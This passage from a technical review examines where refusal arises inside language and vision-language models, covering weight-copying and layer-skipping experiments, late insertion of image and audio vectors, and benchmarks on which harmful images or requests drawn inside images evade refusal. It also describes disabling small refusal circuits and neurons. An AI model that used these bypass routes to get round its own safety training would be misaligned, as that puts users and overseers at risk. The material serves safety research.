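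Interventions give stronger evidence. Weng and colleagues took 100 harmless prompts and replaced the outputs of selected attention layers, at the last position, with those from matching harmful prompts. Gemma 4 12B then refused 58 of them instead of 14. When the researchers also restored the original outputs of selected later MLPs, refusals fell to 16. Restoring attention outputs at the same depth instead of MLP outputs removed much less of the effect in each of three models tested on held-out prompts. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, replacing the attention outputs with those from harmful prompts barely changed the answers.

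The MLPs that affect refusal seem to be spread over many layers. In one test on Gemma 4 12B, restoring the selected MLPs removed 82% of the shift towards refusal, but restoring a random set of the same size removed 74%.

Attention may also help write the refusal direction. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) identified heads that detect harm and later heads that contribute to this direction. In five of six models, swapping the detection heads' outputs between harmful and neutral prompts moved the later heads 20–71% of the way from their state on one type of prompt to their state on the other. The rest of the difference must have reached the later heads by other routes.

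Turning recognition of harm into refusal also takes depth. Looped models send their states through the same layers several times, so researchers can make them shallower by running fewer loops, without deleting any weights. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) did this with Ouro-1.4B, which at full depth refused 95% of harmful prompts and 15% of harmless ones. After one loop, the model's states still held information about harmfulness, but it refused harmless prompts 10 percentage points more often than harmful ones. Adding the refusal direction at this point raised refusal rates for both kinds of prompt by similar amounts.

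### The middle or the end of the network

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for the weights that produce refusals. In two pairs of models with identical architectures, they copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the one without safety training. One pair is built on Qwen, with 28 layers, and the other on Llama 3.1 8B, with 32. From each of three prompt collections, TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, they kept up to 30 prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. Each cell below gives the refusals out of 30 for the three collections, in that order.

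| Weights copied | Qwen pair | Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| MLP, all layers | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| MLP, layers 8–11 only | 7, 3, 10 | 2, 0, 1 |
| Attention and MLP, first half | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Attention and MLP, second half | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |

Copying the MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. On a larger set of 100 prompts for the Qwen pair, copying the MLP weights transferred 61 refusals and copying the attention weights transferred 8. The MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B contain about four times as many weights as its attention modules, which may explain some of the gap. Copying the MLP weights also transferred mistaken refusals, as the Qwen hybrid refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts chosen because the safety-trained model wrongly refuses them.

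Zong and colleagues then divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, choosing the block that raised refusals most at each step. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches, one for each combination of model pair and prompt collection, but not always by a clear margin. In one search they tied with four other blocks, and in another no block produced any refusals, so the choice depended on the number of other safe answers. With 100 prompts, layers 8–11 alone produced 13 refusals, and layers 20–23 alone produced 11. Results for the two halves of the network also differed between model pairs. The second half transferred more refusals than the first in the Qwen pair (44 against 24 on the larger set) but hardly any in the Llama pair.

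The early middle of the network still matters in these models, while Weng and colleagues found that layers near the end write refusals most strongly. Both findings can be right because the experiments measure different things. Copying weights shows which changes to a model make it refuse more, while the refusal evidence score shows where refusal tokens become more probable. If new weights in layer 8 change the hidden state, an unchanged MLP in layer 28 may then make refusal tokens more probable. Even without safety training, the base models in *SafeEvo* (2026) refused 15–48% of harmful requests.

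*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of one multilingual model, found the same order. The model detected harm in its middle layers, and the change that accompanied refusal grew towards the end of the network. That change was almost at right angles to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 made refusal tokens more probable there, but the effect faded within about two layers and never reached the output, so a harm signal in the middle of a network doesn't automatically become a refusal.

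An earlier paper, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), had proposed a more compact location, a few consecutive middle layers. It first compared hidden states for harmful and harmless requests to find where they begin to differ, then scaled groups of layers and measured how often the model wrongly refused harmless prompts. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026), Li, Su and colleagues repeated both stages. The first gave consistent results across ten datasets, but they could not reproduce the wrongful-refusal results of the second or use it to find a unique set of layers. Three methods that look for individual weights or neurons also chose partly different ones for each dataset. These results suggest that harmful and harmless requests separate across a broad zone, and that the layers that produce refusal have no sharp boundary.

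Refusal may still depend on few weights. In three models, *SafeEvo* found circuits with under 1% of the parameters, and disabling them reduced refusal to between 0% and 0.63%. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) disabled the attention modules of a 40-layer model one layer at a time, testing 16 prompts that the model normally refused. Only disabling the first layer's attention made a clear difference. Refusal fell to 69%, but many answers also became incoherent, so the drop was probably due to general damage. Both findings can hold if a small circuit spans many layers and still works after losing any one of them. Late insertion is a harsher test because it skips several early layers at once.

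### What the last position can still read

A photograph that enters late skips the early layers only at its own positions. The control token at the end of the prompt still passes through every layer, and it can read the photograph's positions wherever a head attends to them. If n is the last position, a head in layer ℓ adds

o(n) = Σ A(n, j) W h(j)

to the residual stream there. Here h(j) is the hidden state entering the layer, and W combines the head's value and output matrices. (The formula leaves out the rescaling of h(j).) Suppose that later MLPs look for harm along a direction u. The head then supplies this much evidence:

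e = u · o(n) = Σ A(n, j) (w · h(j)), with w = Wᵀu

Position j contributes only if the head attends to it and the state at j has a component along w, the direction along which this head can detect harm.

In an invented model, the first number in a state represents harm in the form early layers use for words, and the second represents harm in the form middle layers use for meanings. A head in layer 4 reads the first number, and a head in layer 12 reads the second. Each head gives the relevant position an attention weight of 0.4. The typed word "bomb" has the state (1, 0) at layer 4, and the layers in between change it to (0, 1) by layer 12. A visual token of a bomb resembles middle-layer text from the start, and its state stays at (0.1, 1) throughout.

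| Input | Evidence from layer 4 | Evidence from layer 12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed word | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Visual token, enters at the input | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.44 |
| The same token, inserted at layer 8 | 0 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A vector (1, 0), inserted at layer 8 | 0 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

The early head barely detects the visual token, but the later head responds to it as strongly as to the word. The model refuses both the picture and the word if the late MLPs write a refusal when the evidence reaches 0.3, but only the word if the threshold is 0.6. Inserting the visual token at layer 8 reduces the evidence by only 0.04, because the early head barely detects the token anyway.

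In the last row, the damage comes from skipping layers. This vector has the form of an early state and needed layers 4 to 11 to convert it, but it entered halfway through, and the remaining layers don't complete the conversion. So late insertion should harm recognition most when the injected vectors still need early processing. This is less likely for images from a trained adapter, because visual tokens resemble text representations in the middle layers.

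A later head can also fail for reasons unrelated to skipped layers. If the layer-12 head gives the picture an attention weight of 0.05, its evidence falls from 0.40 to 0.05. Arditi and colleagues found a similar effect with text in a small Qwen model. The heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction at the last position normally attended to the instruction, but their attention shifted to an adversarial suffix (a string optimised to prevent refusal) when one was added. With images, the cause could be a mismatch between the picture's keys and the head's queries, or the large number of visual tokens sharing the attention.

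Many visual tokens have very large norms, which could drown out a harm signal at the image's own positions. This is less of a problem at text positions, because a head that reads the image rescales the visual tokens first and writes the result into the text position's residual stream, which doesn't have their large norm. If the head can detect the harm at all, the evidence reaches later modules at a normal size.

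The last position passes through every layer, but its early layers run before much of the image's content has arrived. The merging test by Harwath and colleagues suggests that Gemma 4's text positions can do without the image until about layer 12. If only layers 1 to 8 can recognise a certain kind of harm, they can't recognise it at a text position that receives the image's content at layer 12.

The model's own words give it another chance to refuse. When it writes "pipe bomb" in its answer, those tokens enter through the vocabulary table and pass through all the layers. But they may come too late, because refusal writing is strongest just before the answer begins. Reasoning models could do better, since they may describe the picture before answering. Weng and colleagues tested six such models on text and found that harmfulness remained readable during the reasoning, while strong refusal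 writing appeared only at the start of the answer. If the reasoning names the bomb, the last position before the answer can attend to ordinary words that every layer has processed.

Skipped processing can therefore defeat refusal only under fairly strict conditions. The early layers must contribute something to recognising harm that neither the encoder and adapter before them nor the layers after them can replace. Later attention heads must fail to move enough evidence of harm to the position where the model starts its answer, and the late MLPs must not write a refusal without that evidence. The same heads must still move enough of the picture's content for a useful answer, because a model can't explain how to build the bomb in a photograph unless its text positions receive some information about that bomb.

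## What happens when early layers are skipped

Late insertion is the most direct way to test the effect of skipping early layers, because the image bypasses them. Researchers have tested several late-insertion models on ordinary questions about pictures, sounds and molecules. What researchers can learn about refusal from these tests depends partly on the limits of stitching, an older, related technique.

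### What a successful stitch shows

In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) joined the first layers of several image classifiers to the last layers of AlexNet. AlexNet has five convolutional layers and misclassifies 43% of test images. When the parts were joined directly, the hybrids got more than 99% wrong, because two networks can represent the same features in different coordinates. Adding a trained linear layer between the parts removed many of these errors. The error was 43%, the same as AlexNet's, when the first layer came from a network trained on photographs of places, and 65% when the first five layers did. It was only 50% when the five layers came from a network trained on the same task as AlexNet.

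Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a measurement. Let r be the first part of the donor, A the receiving network and A(>ℓ) its layers after layer ℓ. They look for the map s, from a family S of simple maps, that gives the lowest loss:

L(ℓ) = min Loss(A(>ℓ) ∘ s ∘ r), over all s in S

The stitching penalty is L(ℓ) minus the loss of A alone. The maps have to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network to a trained one and got a high penalty, especially at later layers. When they also fine-tuned the receiving layers, the results could be too similar to tell a trained donor from a random one.

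A small penalty shows that the donor supplies what A's later layers need for the chosen task, in a form that a simple map can convert. Information that the task doesn't use has no effect on it. If someone appends a thousand random numbers to the donor's output, the stitch can discard them at no cost, which Bansal and colleagues count as an advantage of the method. For refusal it is a weakness. Suppose later layers read harm along a direction u, and captioning doesn't depend on that direction at all. Then, for a donor output x and any vector m, the two maps

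s(x) and s(x) + u (m · x)

produce equally good captions. One may transmit the harm signal and the other may cancel it, and training on captions gives no reason to prefer either. In practice the two kinds of information probably overlap, since a model that captions a bomb correctly must represent the bomb somehow, so a stitch would seldom remove every trace of harm.

Other work on stitching supports this caution. *Model Stitching* (2023) suggests that a stitch between classifiers may succeed by passing on little more than the image's class. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports that the standard method can overlook incompatibilities between robust and non-robust networks. Two networks can therefore look interchangeable on ordinary images and still differ in how they handle difficult ones.

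In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected image encoders to the input of GPT-J, a text model with 6 billion parameters. They froze both networks and trained only a linear map between them on captions. With the CLIP encoder, the captions scored 43.9 on the NoCaps benchmark, against 38.7 for a comparison model in which the encoder and extra modules inside the language model were also trained.

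A stitch between an image encoder and a language model can lose detail but still pass on useful information. With BEIT, an encoder trained on images alone, GPT-J correctly named the animal in a photograph 13% of the time, compared with 59% with CLIP and 0.4% with an untrained encoder. The wrong answers with BEIT were usually similar animals, which on average shared 62% of their listed properties with the right one. A model might learn from such an input that a picture shows laboratory equipment but not which substance someone is making. If refusal depends on knowing the substance, the model could fail to refuse even while its captions remain plausible. Merullo and colleagues could not have observed this failure because GPT-J has no refusal training.

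### Late insertion with and without retraining

In DeepInsert, the late-insertion design by Choraria and colleagues, only the text passes through the first few layers. The software then puts the image, audio or molecular vectors back in their places in the sequence and adjusts the position numbers and the KV cache so that the two parts fit. Results were noticeably worse when the early layers still processed the image but hid it from the text.

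The researchers trained a separate model for each insertion layer, using the original recipes and settings. They also tried insertion without retraining, by sending a finished model's adapter output to a later layer. The table shows results for both methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B and on LTU, an audio model of similar size. The LLaVA average covers eight benchmarks, including POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present in a picture. VocalSound tests recognition of human vocal sounds.

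| Layers skipped | LLaVA average, retrained | POPE, retrained | POPE, not retrained | VocalSound, retrained | VocalSound, not retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.2 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 4 | 58.3 | 86.0 | 84.4 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| 8 | 56.9 | 84.8 | 77.9 | 57.3 | 41.2 |
| 12 | 54.9 | 83.9 | 56.3 | 56.4 | 31.1 |
| 16 | – | – | 47.8 | 52.7 | 32.4 |

After retraining, LLaVA's average score did not fall when visual tokens skipped the first four of its 32 layers, and fell about one point when they skipped eight. The 13-billion-parameter version averaged 60.5 with insertion at either the input or layer 4, and 59.6 at layer 8. In LLaVA-NeXT, which uses about 2,000 visual tokens per image instead of 576, insertion at layer 4 lowered the average from 63.7 to 63.2, although the late-insertion models had also seen slightly less training data.

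Audio and molecular inputs could skip many more layers with little or no loss. LTU's average over five sound-classification tests fell only from 51.4 to 50.1 when the audio skipped 24 layers, and its captions were about as good as before. MolCA, which describes molecules with a 24-layer language model, matched or beat its baseline when the molecular vectors skipped half the layers. Choraria and colleagues suggest this is because LTU and MolCA compress each input into 32 vectors, which leaves the language model with less to process. The tasks may also be easier, since naming a sound requires less detail than answering questions about a crowded picture.

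With the image inserted at layer 12, LLaVA's POPE score dropped to 56.3 without retraining but was 83.9 with it. The image skipped the same 12 layers in both cases, so most of that drop must come from a mismatch between the image vectors and the later layers rather than from the missing early processing. At layer 4, even the unadapted vectors worked almost as well as usual, which agrees with the LatentLens finding that visual tokens already resemble middle-layer text when they enter the language model. However, these tests required only short answers. The models' answers became shorter as the insertion moved deeper, and the audio captions became too poor to evaluate.

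Choraria and colleagues also trained a small module to choose the insertion layer for each prompt. They rewarded it for accurate predictions and for skipping layers, and its choices averaged just below layer 5. This is weak support for layer 4 as the natural insertion point, because the average depends on how heavily the reward weights skipping layers.

Retraining makes DeepInsert a looser test than a strict stitch. LLaVA's standard recipe also updates the language model's own weights, and LTU and MolCA add small trainable changes to theirs, so later layers can learn to do what the early layers did. Training strongly favours this for recognising objects, because the data are full of questions about them, but does little to favour it for recognising harm unless the data include harmful requests with refusals. Fine-tuning alone may also weaken refusals, so if a retrained model refused less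 often, that would not prove that skipping layers was the cause.

### What the early layers do with an image

Fan and colleagues tested late insertion in LLaVA-1.5-7B as part of the study that introduced EmbedLens, a tool that looks up the nearest token embeddings for a vector. They first sorted the model's visual tokens into three groups:

- Sink tokens are nearly identical for every image. Some of them attract a lot of attention, either in the image encoder or in the language model, but they carry no information about the particular picture.
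- Dead tokens also barely vary between images, and text positions pay little attention to them. They make up about 30% of the total.
- Alive tokens, about 60% of the total, carry the content of the image.

With the sink tokens deleted, the model averaged 52.8 over 12 benchmarks, compared with 52.7 for the full model. Deleting the dead tokens raised the average to 53.7, while deleting the same number of other tokens at random lowered it to 50.1. Dead tokens received under 8% of the attention from text to the image at every layer, so they are very unlikely to draw attention away from a harmful object. These groups may be specific to older models, since Fan and colleagues did not find the same repetitive clusters in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL.

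Fan and colleagues' retrained late-insertion models showed much the same pattern as DeepInsert. The average score was 53.2 with insertion at layer 4, 53.3 at layer 5 and 52.9 at layer 6, then fell to 51.9 at layer 8 and 51.3 at layer 10. Most of the early gain came from tests in which the model locates an object from a description, where the score rose from 54.0 to 56.8 at layer 5. They conclude that the first layers disturb spatial information. But deleting the dead tokens raised the same score to 57.7 without skipping any layers, so the early layers may not be the main cause.

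They also retrained models in which either the attention modules or the MLPs could no longer change the image positions. Scores on general questions stayed within one point of the original. The object-location score fell to 37.2 in one of the two versions, but two tables in the paper are inconsistent about which one. So for many questions, the text positions can use an image that the language model has never processed at the image positions. If a model recognises harm in a picture through processing at those positions, these benchmarks would not detect the loss of that ability.

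Skipped processing can also move to later layers. In the normal model, about 2% of the visual tokens on a labelled object had that object's name among their nearest embeddings at the input, and this rose to about 10% after layer 7. In the late-insertion models, the share at entry was almost the same whichever layer the image entered at, and it then rose over more of the following layers. So the adapter didn't replace the missing processing, and the remaining layers did at least some of it. Later layers might also take over recognising harm, but only if they can perform that computation.

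The text positions of an ordinary LLaVA model seem to make little use of the image's content in the early layers. In *VisiPruner*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) redirected all text-to-image attention in these layers to a single randomly chosen visual token, and accuracy barely changed. When they instead blocked this attention completely in layers 1 to 7, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 62.0% to 57.2%. Their explanation is that attention weights must sum to one, so the weight that would have gone to visual tokens goes to other positions and distorts their states.

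Larger models show a similar pattern. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) found that InternVL2-76B, which has 80 layers, could still describe photographs fairly well when other positions had access to the image only in a middle quarter of the layers. When the typed instruction's positions couldn't attend to the image, the descriptions had no objects in common with the normal ones, even though the answer's positions still could. When only the answer's positions lost access, the overlap score was 0.4 out of 1.

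If a user sends a photograph of a bomb and types "How do I build this?", inserting the photograph at layer 4 instead of at the input should make little difference to refusal, because the typed words probably receive most of its content in later layers anyway. Encoder-free models such as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 are an exception, because their early layers process the image as an encoder would, and late insertion would skip that processing.

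### Models that pass each other hidden states

Language models can also receive vectors from other language models. In a latent multi-agent system, several models share a task, and one passes its KV cache to the next instead of writing a message. *KVMARK* (2026) explains that this needs no extra training when the models have the same architecture. The receiver doesn't tokenise this input or process it from the embedding layer up. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) lists other designs, including sending final-layer hidden states and translating caches between different models.

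A model that receives another model's cache skips layers only in a limited sense. If the two models have identical weights, the sender's cache of a typed request holds the same keys and values that the receiver would have computed, so the receiver should refuse as often as if it had read the request itself. The refusal rate can change if the weights differ, for instance because someone has removed the sender's refusal training. Even then, the sender's states probably contain information about harm, since Zhou and colleagues could detect it equally well in models without safety training. The receiver also computes the last position with its own late MLPs, so it may still write a refusal. The risk is greater if the cache already includes the beginning of an answer, because refusal writing is strongest just before the answer starts.

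If one model's final-layer hidden states enter at another model's input, they pass through all of the receiver's layers. However, the first model produced those vectors to predict its own next word, so they may differ from the embeddings the receiver normally takes as input. Weak refusal is then more likely to result from this mismatch than from skipped layers. The same is true of Coconut, a reasoning method that feeds a model's last hidden state back as its next input in place of a word's embedding.

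Written reasoning affects whether a model refuses, so reasoning in vectors could too. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that fixing the written reasoning of four open models made their final choice between refusing and complying much more consistent. In models trained to imitate a stronger one, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could completely determine the outcome. If a model does this reasoning in vectors, refusal training on written reasoning may affect it less. But it isn't clear that such vectors contain comparable reasoning. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) suggests that Coconut may rely on shortcuts.

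According to *When Latent Agents Lie*, the papers it reviewed on these channels mainly address cooperation, efficiency and transfer between models. Security work includes *LCGuard* (2026), which tries to keep private information out of shared caches, and *Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026), which covers communication between different models. The experiment that ran the looped model Ouro-1.4B with fewer loops did measure refusal, but it reduced the depth for every position, including the one that starts the answer. Late insertion leaves that position at full depth, so it should damage refusal less.

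### The missing experiment

Neither Choraria and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues measured refusal. The DeepInsert paper states in an appendix that efficiency "neither increases nor decreases susceptibility" to adversarial prompts, but reports no test of this. The two groups' results show that models can skip early layers and keep their ordinary abilities. Finding out whether the models also keep their refusals requires an experiment that varies the insertion layer, holds task accuracy constant and measures the response to matched harmful requests.

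The experiment should start with a language model that reliably refuses harmful text, and freeze its weights. The researchers would train only the adapters, one for each insertion layer (say 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16), all on the same harmless captions. Freezing the weights ensures that fine-tuning hasn't weakened refusal. It also prevents later layers from adapting, so the results would show how well the existing refusal training works on inputs inserted at later layers.

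Each harmful request needs several matched versions. In one, the picture shows something harmful and the typed question is neutral, as in "How do I build this?". In another, the user types the full harmful request next to a harmless picture. A third pairs the neutral question with a harmless picture of a similar object, to detect a model that refuses everything. The comparison should include only pictures whose content the model identifies correctly at every insertion layer. Otherwise a model could appear unsafe because it failed to recognise a bomb, or safe because its answer was useless. The scoring also needs a separate category for incoherent and irrelevant answers, so that they aren't counted as safe.

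Let P(ℓ) be the percentage of requests that the model refuses when the harm is in a picture inserted at layer ℓ, and T(ℓ) the percentage when the harm is typed. The effect of skipping layers is then

D(ℓ) = [P(0) − P(ℓ)] − [T(0) − T(ℓ)]

Suppose the model refuses 60% of harmful pictures inserted at the input and 35% of those inserted at layer 8, while refusals of typed harmful requests fall from 90% to 88%. D(8) is the 25-point drop for pictures minus the 2-point drop for typed requests, or 23 percentage points. Subtracting the drop for typed requests removes any general effect of moving a picture, such as the loss of visual tokens that absorb attention in the first layer. To check for this effect directly, researchers could leave one fixed, uninformative vector in the early layers. About 400 requests per condition would usually be enough to detect a 10-point difference between two refusal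 rates, but measuring D would take more because it combines four rates.

If skipped processing is the main cause of weak refusal, D should grow with depth. If missing training is the main cause, refusal should already be weak when the picture enters at the input and change little when it enters at later layers. A positive D could still be due to the adapter, because an adapter trained on captions may discard the harm signal without making the captions worse. To test this, researchers could train a second set of adapters to reproduce the states that the model computes at layer ℓ for written descriptions of harmless pictures. If these adapters restored refusal with the same layers skipped, the problem would be the form of the vectors rather than the missing layers.

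For images, D is probably small at layer 4, because text positions use little of the picture before then. Audio is a better place to look for a large effect. LTU could still classify sounds that entered after layer 24 of 32, using only the last quarter of the network. In many chat models, that quarter produces most of the refusal, but the layers that normally detect harm come earlier. A model might therefore interpret a spoken request in the last quarter but have little basis for refusing it.

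## How models respond to ordinary harmful images and speech

Models fail to refuse many harmful photographs that nobody has optimised to deceive them. The room that continuous inputs give an attacker to search can't explain these failures, so tests with such photographs help to distinguish the other explanations. These tests are difficult because they need an image and a text that convey the same request.

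### Matched images and captions

Xu and colleagues collected 20,531 images of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography for *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024). The model LLaVA-NeXT wrote a caption for each image. The researchers then asked three vision-language models to describe the harmful content of either the image or the caption, and a judge model decided whether the answer was harmful. They also gave the captions to the language model inside each of these models. The table shows how often, in percent, each model avoided a harmful answer about guns.

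| Model | Captions, language model alone | Captions, full model | Images, full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 52.5 | 51.9 | 2.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 39.5 | 39.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.4 | 86.9 | 5.7 |

After training on images, the models still refused harmful text almost as often as before, but they rarely refused harmful images. No model refused more than 6% of the images in any of the seven categories.

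The comparison isn't quite fair. A caption leaves out most of a picture's detail and puts the rest into words, often including the word that triggers a refusal. The task was also just to describe the input, and describing a glass of beer does little harm. A model that describes a photograph of a gun might still refuse to explain how to make one.

To find where refusal begins, Xu and colleagues told the models to apologise if an input was harmful, then applied the logit lens to captions that the models refused. If P(j, x) is the probability of token x according to the hidden state after layer j, the change that this layer makes is

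D(j, x) = log [P(j, x) / P(j−1, x)]

The researchers looked for the first layer at which an apology word such as "sorry" rose more than any other token. Attention from the last position to the harmful words in the caption was also strongest around these layers. Blocking that attention in five layers at a time reduced refusals most when the five covered the layers they had identified.

At the same layers, the hidden states of images and their captions were less similar than the vectors that CLIP, a separate image-and-text model, produced for the same pairs. Cosines from different networks are hard to compare, so a second experiment matters more. The researchers averaged the hidden states t₁ to tₘ of a caption and added the result to every visual token v of the matching image:

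v′ = v + (1/m) Σ tᵢ

The models then avoided harmful answers about images much more often, especially when Xu and colleagues added the average at the layers identified earlier. They take this as support for a mismatch in representation. However, the average comes from a caption that names the gun, so it may just supply evidence of harm that the picture's own states lack. Adding only the general difference between text and images, which contains nothing about guns, would have been a cleaner test.

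Their training method, text-guided alignment (TGA), avoids part of this problem because it changes the model instead of adding a caption's states to each harmful image. For every training image, one model writes a caption and another retrieves a related text from a large collection. The vision-language model processes the retrieved text, the image and an instruction together. Let I, C and R be the average hidden states of the image, the caption and the retrieved text at one layer. Besides the usual loss for predicting the answer, TGA minimises

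−cos(I, C) + log(1 + exp[cos(R, C) − cos(I, C)])

summed over all layers. The first term pulls the image towards its own caption. The second penalises the model if the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the image is.

Xu and colleagues trained a model this way on the standard LLaVA data, without examples of refusing harmful images. It avoided harmful answers for 30.8% of the gun images, compared with 2.0% for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model. The language model itself reached 52.5% on captions. The new model's scores on ordinary vision tasks were comparable to those of similar models. The retrieval collection included 5,000 harmful texts, so a harmful image could bring a harmful text into the prompt. But adding retrieved text to LLaVA-1.5 made little difference, and TGA still did better than LLaVA-1.5 without it. The result is therefore evidence for a mismatch, although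 it leaves much of the gap unexplained.

### Varying the picture and the request separately

A harmful picture usually comes with a typed question, and a model may be reacting to either. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, separated the two in ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They combined 472 harmful requests with eight image conditions:

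- no image
- a blank white image
- random noise
- an everyday photograph
- a harmful picture
- the request drawn as plain text
- the request drawn as handwriting
- the request drawn as a poster

They paired each of these with three typed queries: the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, and a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image. This gave 24 versions of each request, or about 11,300 prompts per model. GPT-4o judged which answers were refusals. The table shows refusal rates in percent for the most informative combinations. "Drawn words" means the request in plain text inside the image.

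| Model | Harmful request, no image | Harmful request, harmful picture | Harmless question, harmful picture | Neutral instruction, harmful picture | Neutral instruction, drawn words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 18.6 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 41.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.1 | 25.4 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 96.8 | 24.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
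| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 17.5 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 97.5 | 17.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 5.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.4 | 8.4 | 55.4 | 87.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 17.4 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

Whether a model refused depended mainly on the typed query. When the user typed the harmful request, five of the models refused more than 90% of the time under every image condition. The clearest exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose refusal rate fell by about 14 percentage points when a harmful picture accompanied the request. In roughly half of the cases that changed from refusal to compliance, the model mentioned the picture before complying. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with any image, even a blank one.

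Nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of harmless questions when they came with a harmful picture. A harmless question usually deserves an answer whatever picture comes with it, so these low rates aren't a safety failure. Many of the refusals also had little to do with harm. For example, Gemma 4 31B refused 19.2% of harmless questions with an everyday photograph and 17.4% with a harmful picture. Qwen3-VL-32B was the only model whose refusal rate was more than eight percentage points higher with the harmful picture than with the everyday one.

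The neutral instruction is the most useful condition for studying injected vectors, because the harm is then only in the image. All ten models refused drawn words more often than harmful pictures, by 5.9 to 51.3 points, although both arrive as visual tokens from the same image encoder and pass through the same layers. In seven models, the refusal rate for drawn words was within five points of the rate for the same request typed without an image. Models can therefore refuse harmful content that enters without a vocabulary lookup. This counts against a simple version of skipped processing, in which the early layers fail to process any visual token for harm, because models should then fail to refuse drawn words too.

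Li and colleagues suggest that models refuse an image to the extent that they can read harmful text in it. That fits the pattern, but a request written out in an image also states exactly what the user wants, while a photograph of someone mixing chemicals may have several innocent explanations. Part of the difference in refusals therefore probably comes from the content rather than how the model represents it. The researchers also kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models had refused as plain text, so the text-only refusal rates are high by design. Models could respond differently to less blatant requests.

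The gap between typed instructions and instructions shown in images was wider in other tests. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) reports results for three reasoning models, each given written safety guidance, on 100 prompts from FigStep, a benchmark that puts harmful instructions into images. Moving the instruction from text to an image raised the share of successful attacks from 0% to 51.5% in LLaVA-CoT, from 2.0% to 21.0% in MiMo-VL-7B-RL and from 25.3% to 39.2% in R1-OneVision. So a model may read the words in an image well enough to follow them but apply its safety guidance less reliably than it does with typed text.

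The problem also affects commercial models. In tests for *MMAligner* (2026), moving part of an unsafe request into an image reduced refusals by an average of 31.61% in four open models, by 26.02% in GPT-5.4-mini and by 22.12% in Gemini-3-Flash. Two judge models compared the versions and found the same intent in 97% and 98% of the unsafe pairs, so unclear intent seems unlikely to explain most of the drop. However, a judge that sees both versions side by side may find the intent more easily than a model that sees only one.

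Gemma 4 31B, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and the two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, four of the ten models that Li and colleagues tested, are natively multimodal. This means their developers didn't simply attach an image encoder to a finished text model. These models still refused harmful pictures less often than words drawn in an image, and the thinking version of Qwen3.5-9B had one of the largest gaps, so an adapter added late can't be the only cause. A lack of training to refuse harmful images is still a possible cause, since a model can learn from images and text together and still see few examples of refusing a harmful photograph.

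### Neurons and directions

Li and colleagues next searched for the neurons that produce refusals. They define a neuron as a single number that an attention module or MLP computes, read at the last position of the prompt. They trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts the model had refused from harmless ones it had answered, and shortlisted about 2,000 neurons per model. For each of the strongest candidates, they replaced the neuron's value on harmful prompts with its average on harmless prompts. A neuron passed if the replacement reduced the probability of a refusal significantly more than the same change did in 300 control neurons.

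They ran the search three times, each time disabling the neurons they had already found, because other neurons can take over when one is disabled. The first round found only 38–78% of the final set.

For typed requests, the search found 48 to 130 neurons per model (88 on average), less than 0.01% of the total. Most were in MLPs in the middle layers. Disabling them reduced refusals by 9–33 percentage points on held-out requests from the same datasets and by 2–21 points on a different dataset. For harmful images with the neutral instruction, the search found 0 to 9 neurons. Disabling these reduced refusals by up to 40 points on similar images but by at most 6.3 points on images from other sources. These neurons may respond to peculiarities of the images used in the search, 82.5% of which came from one dataset.

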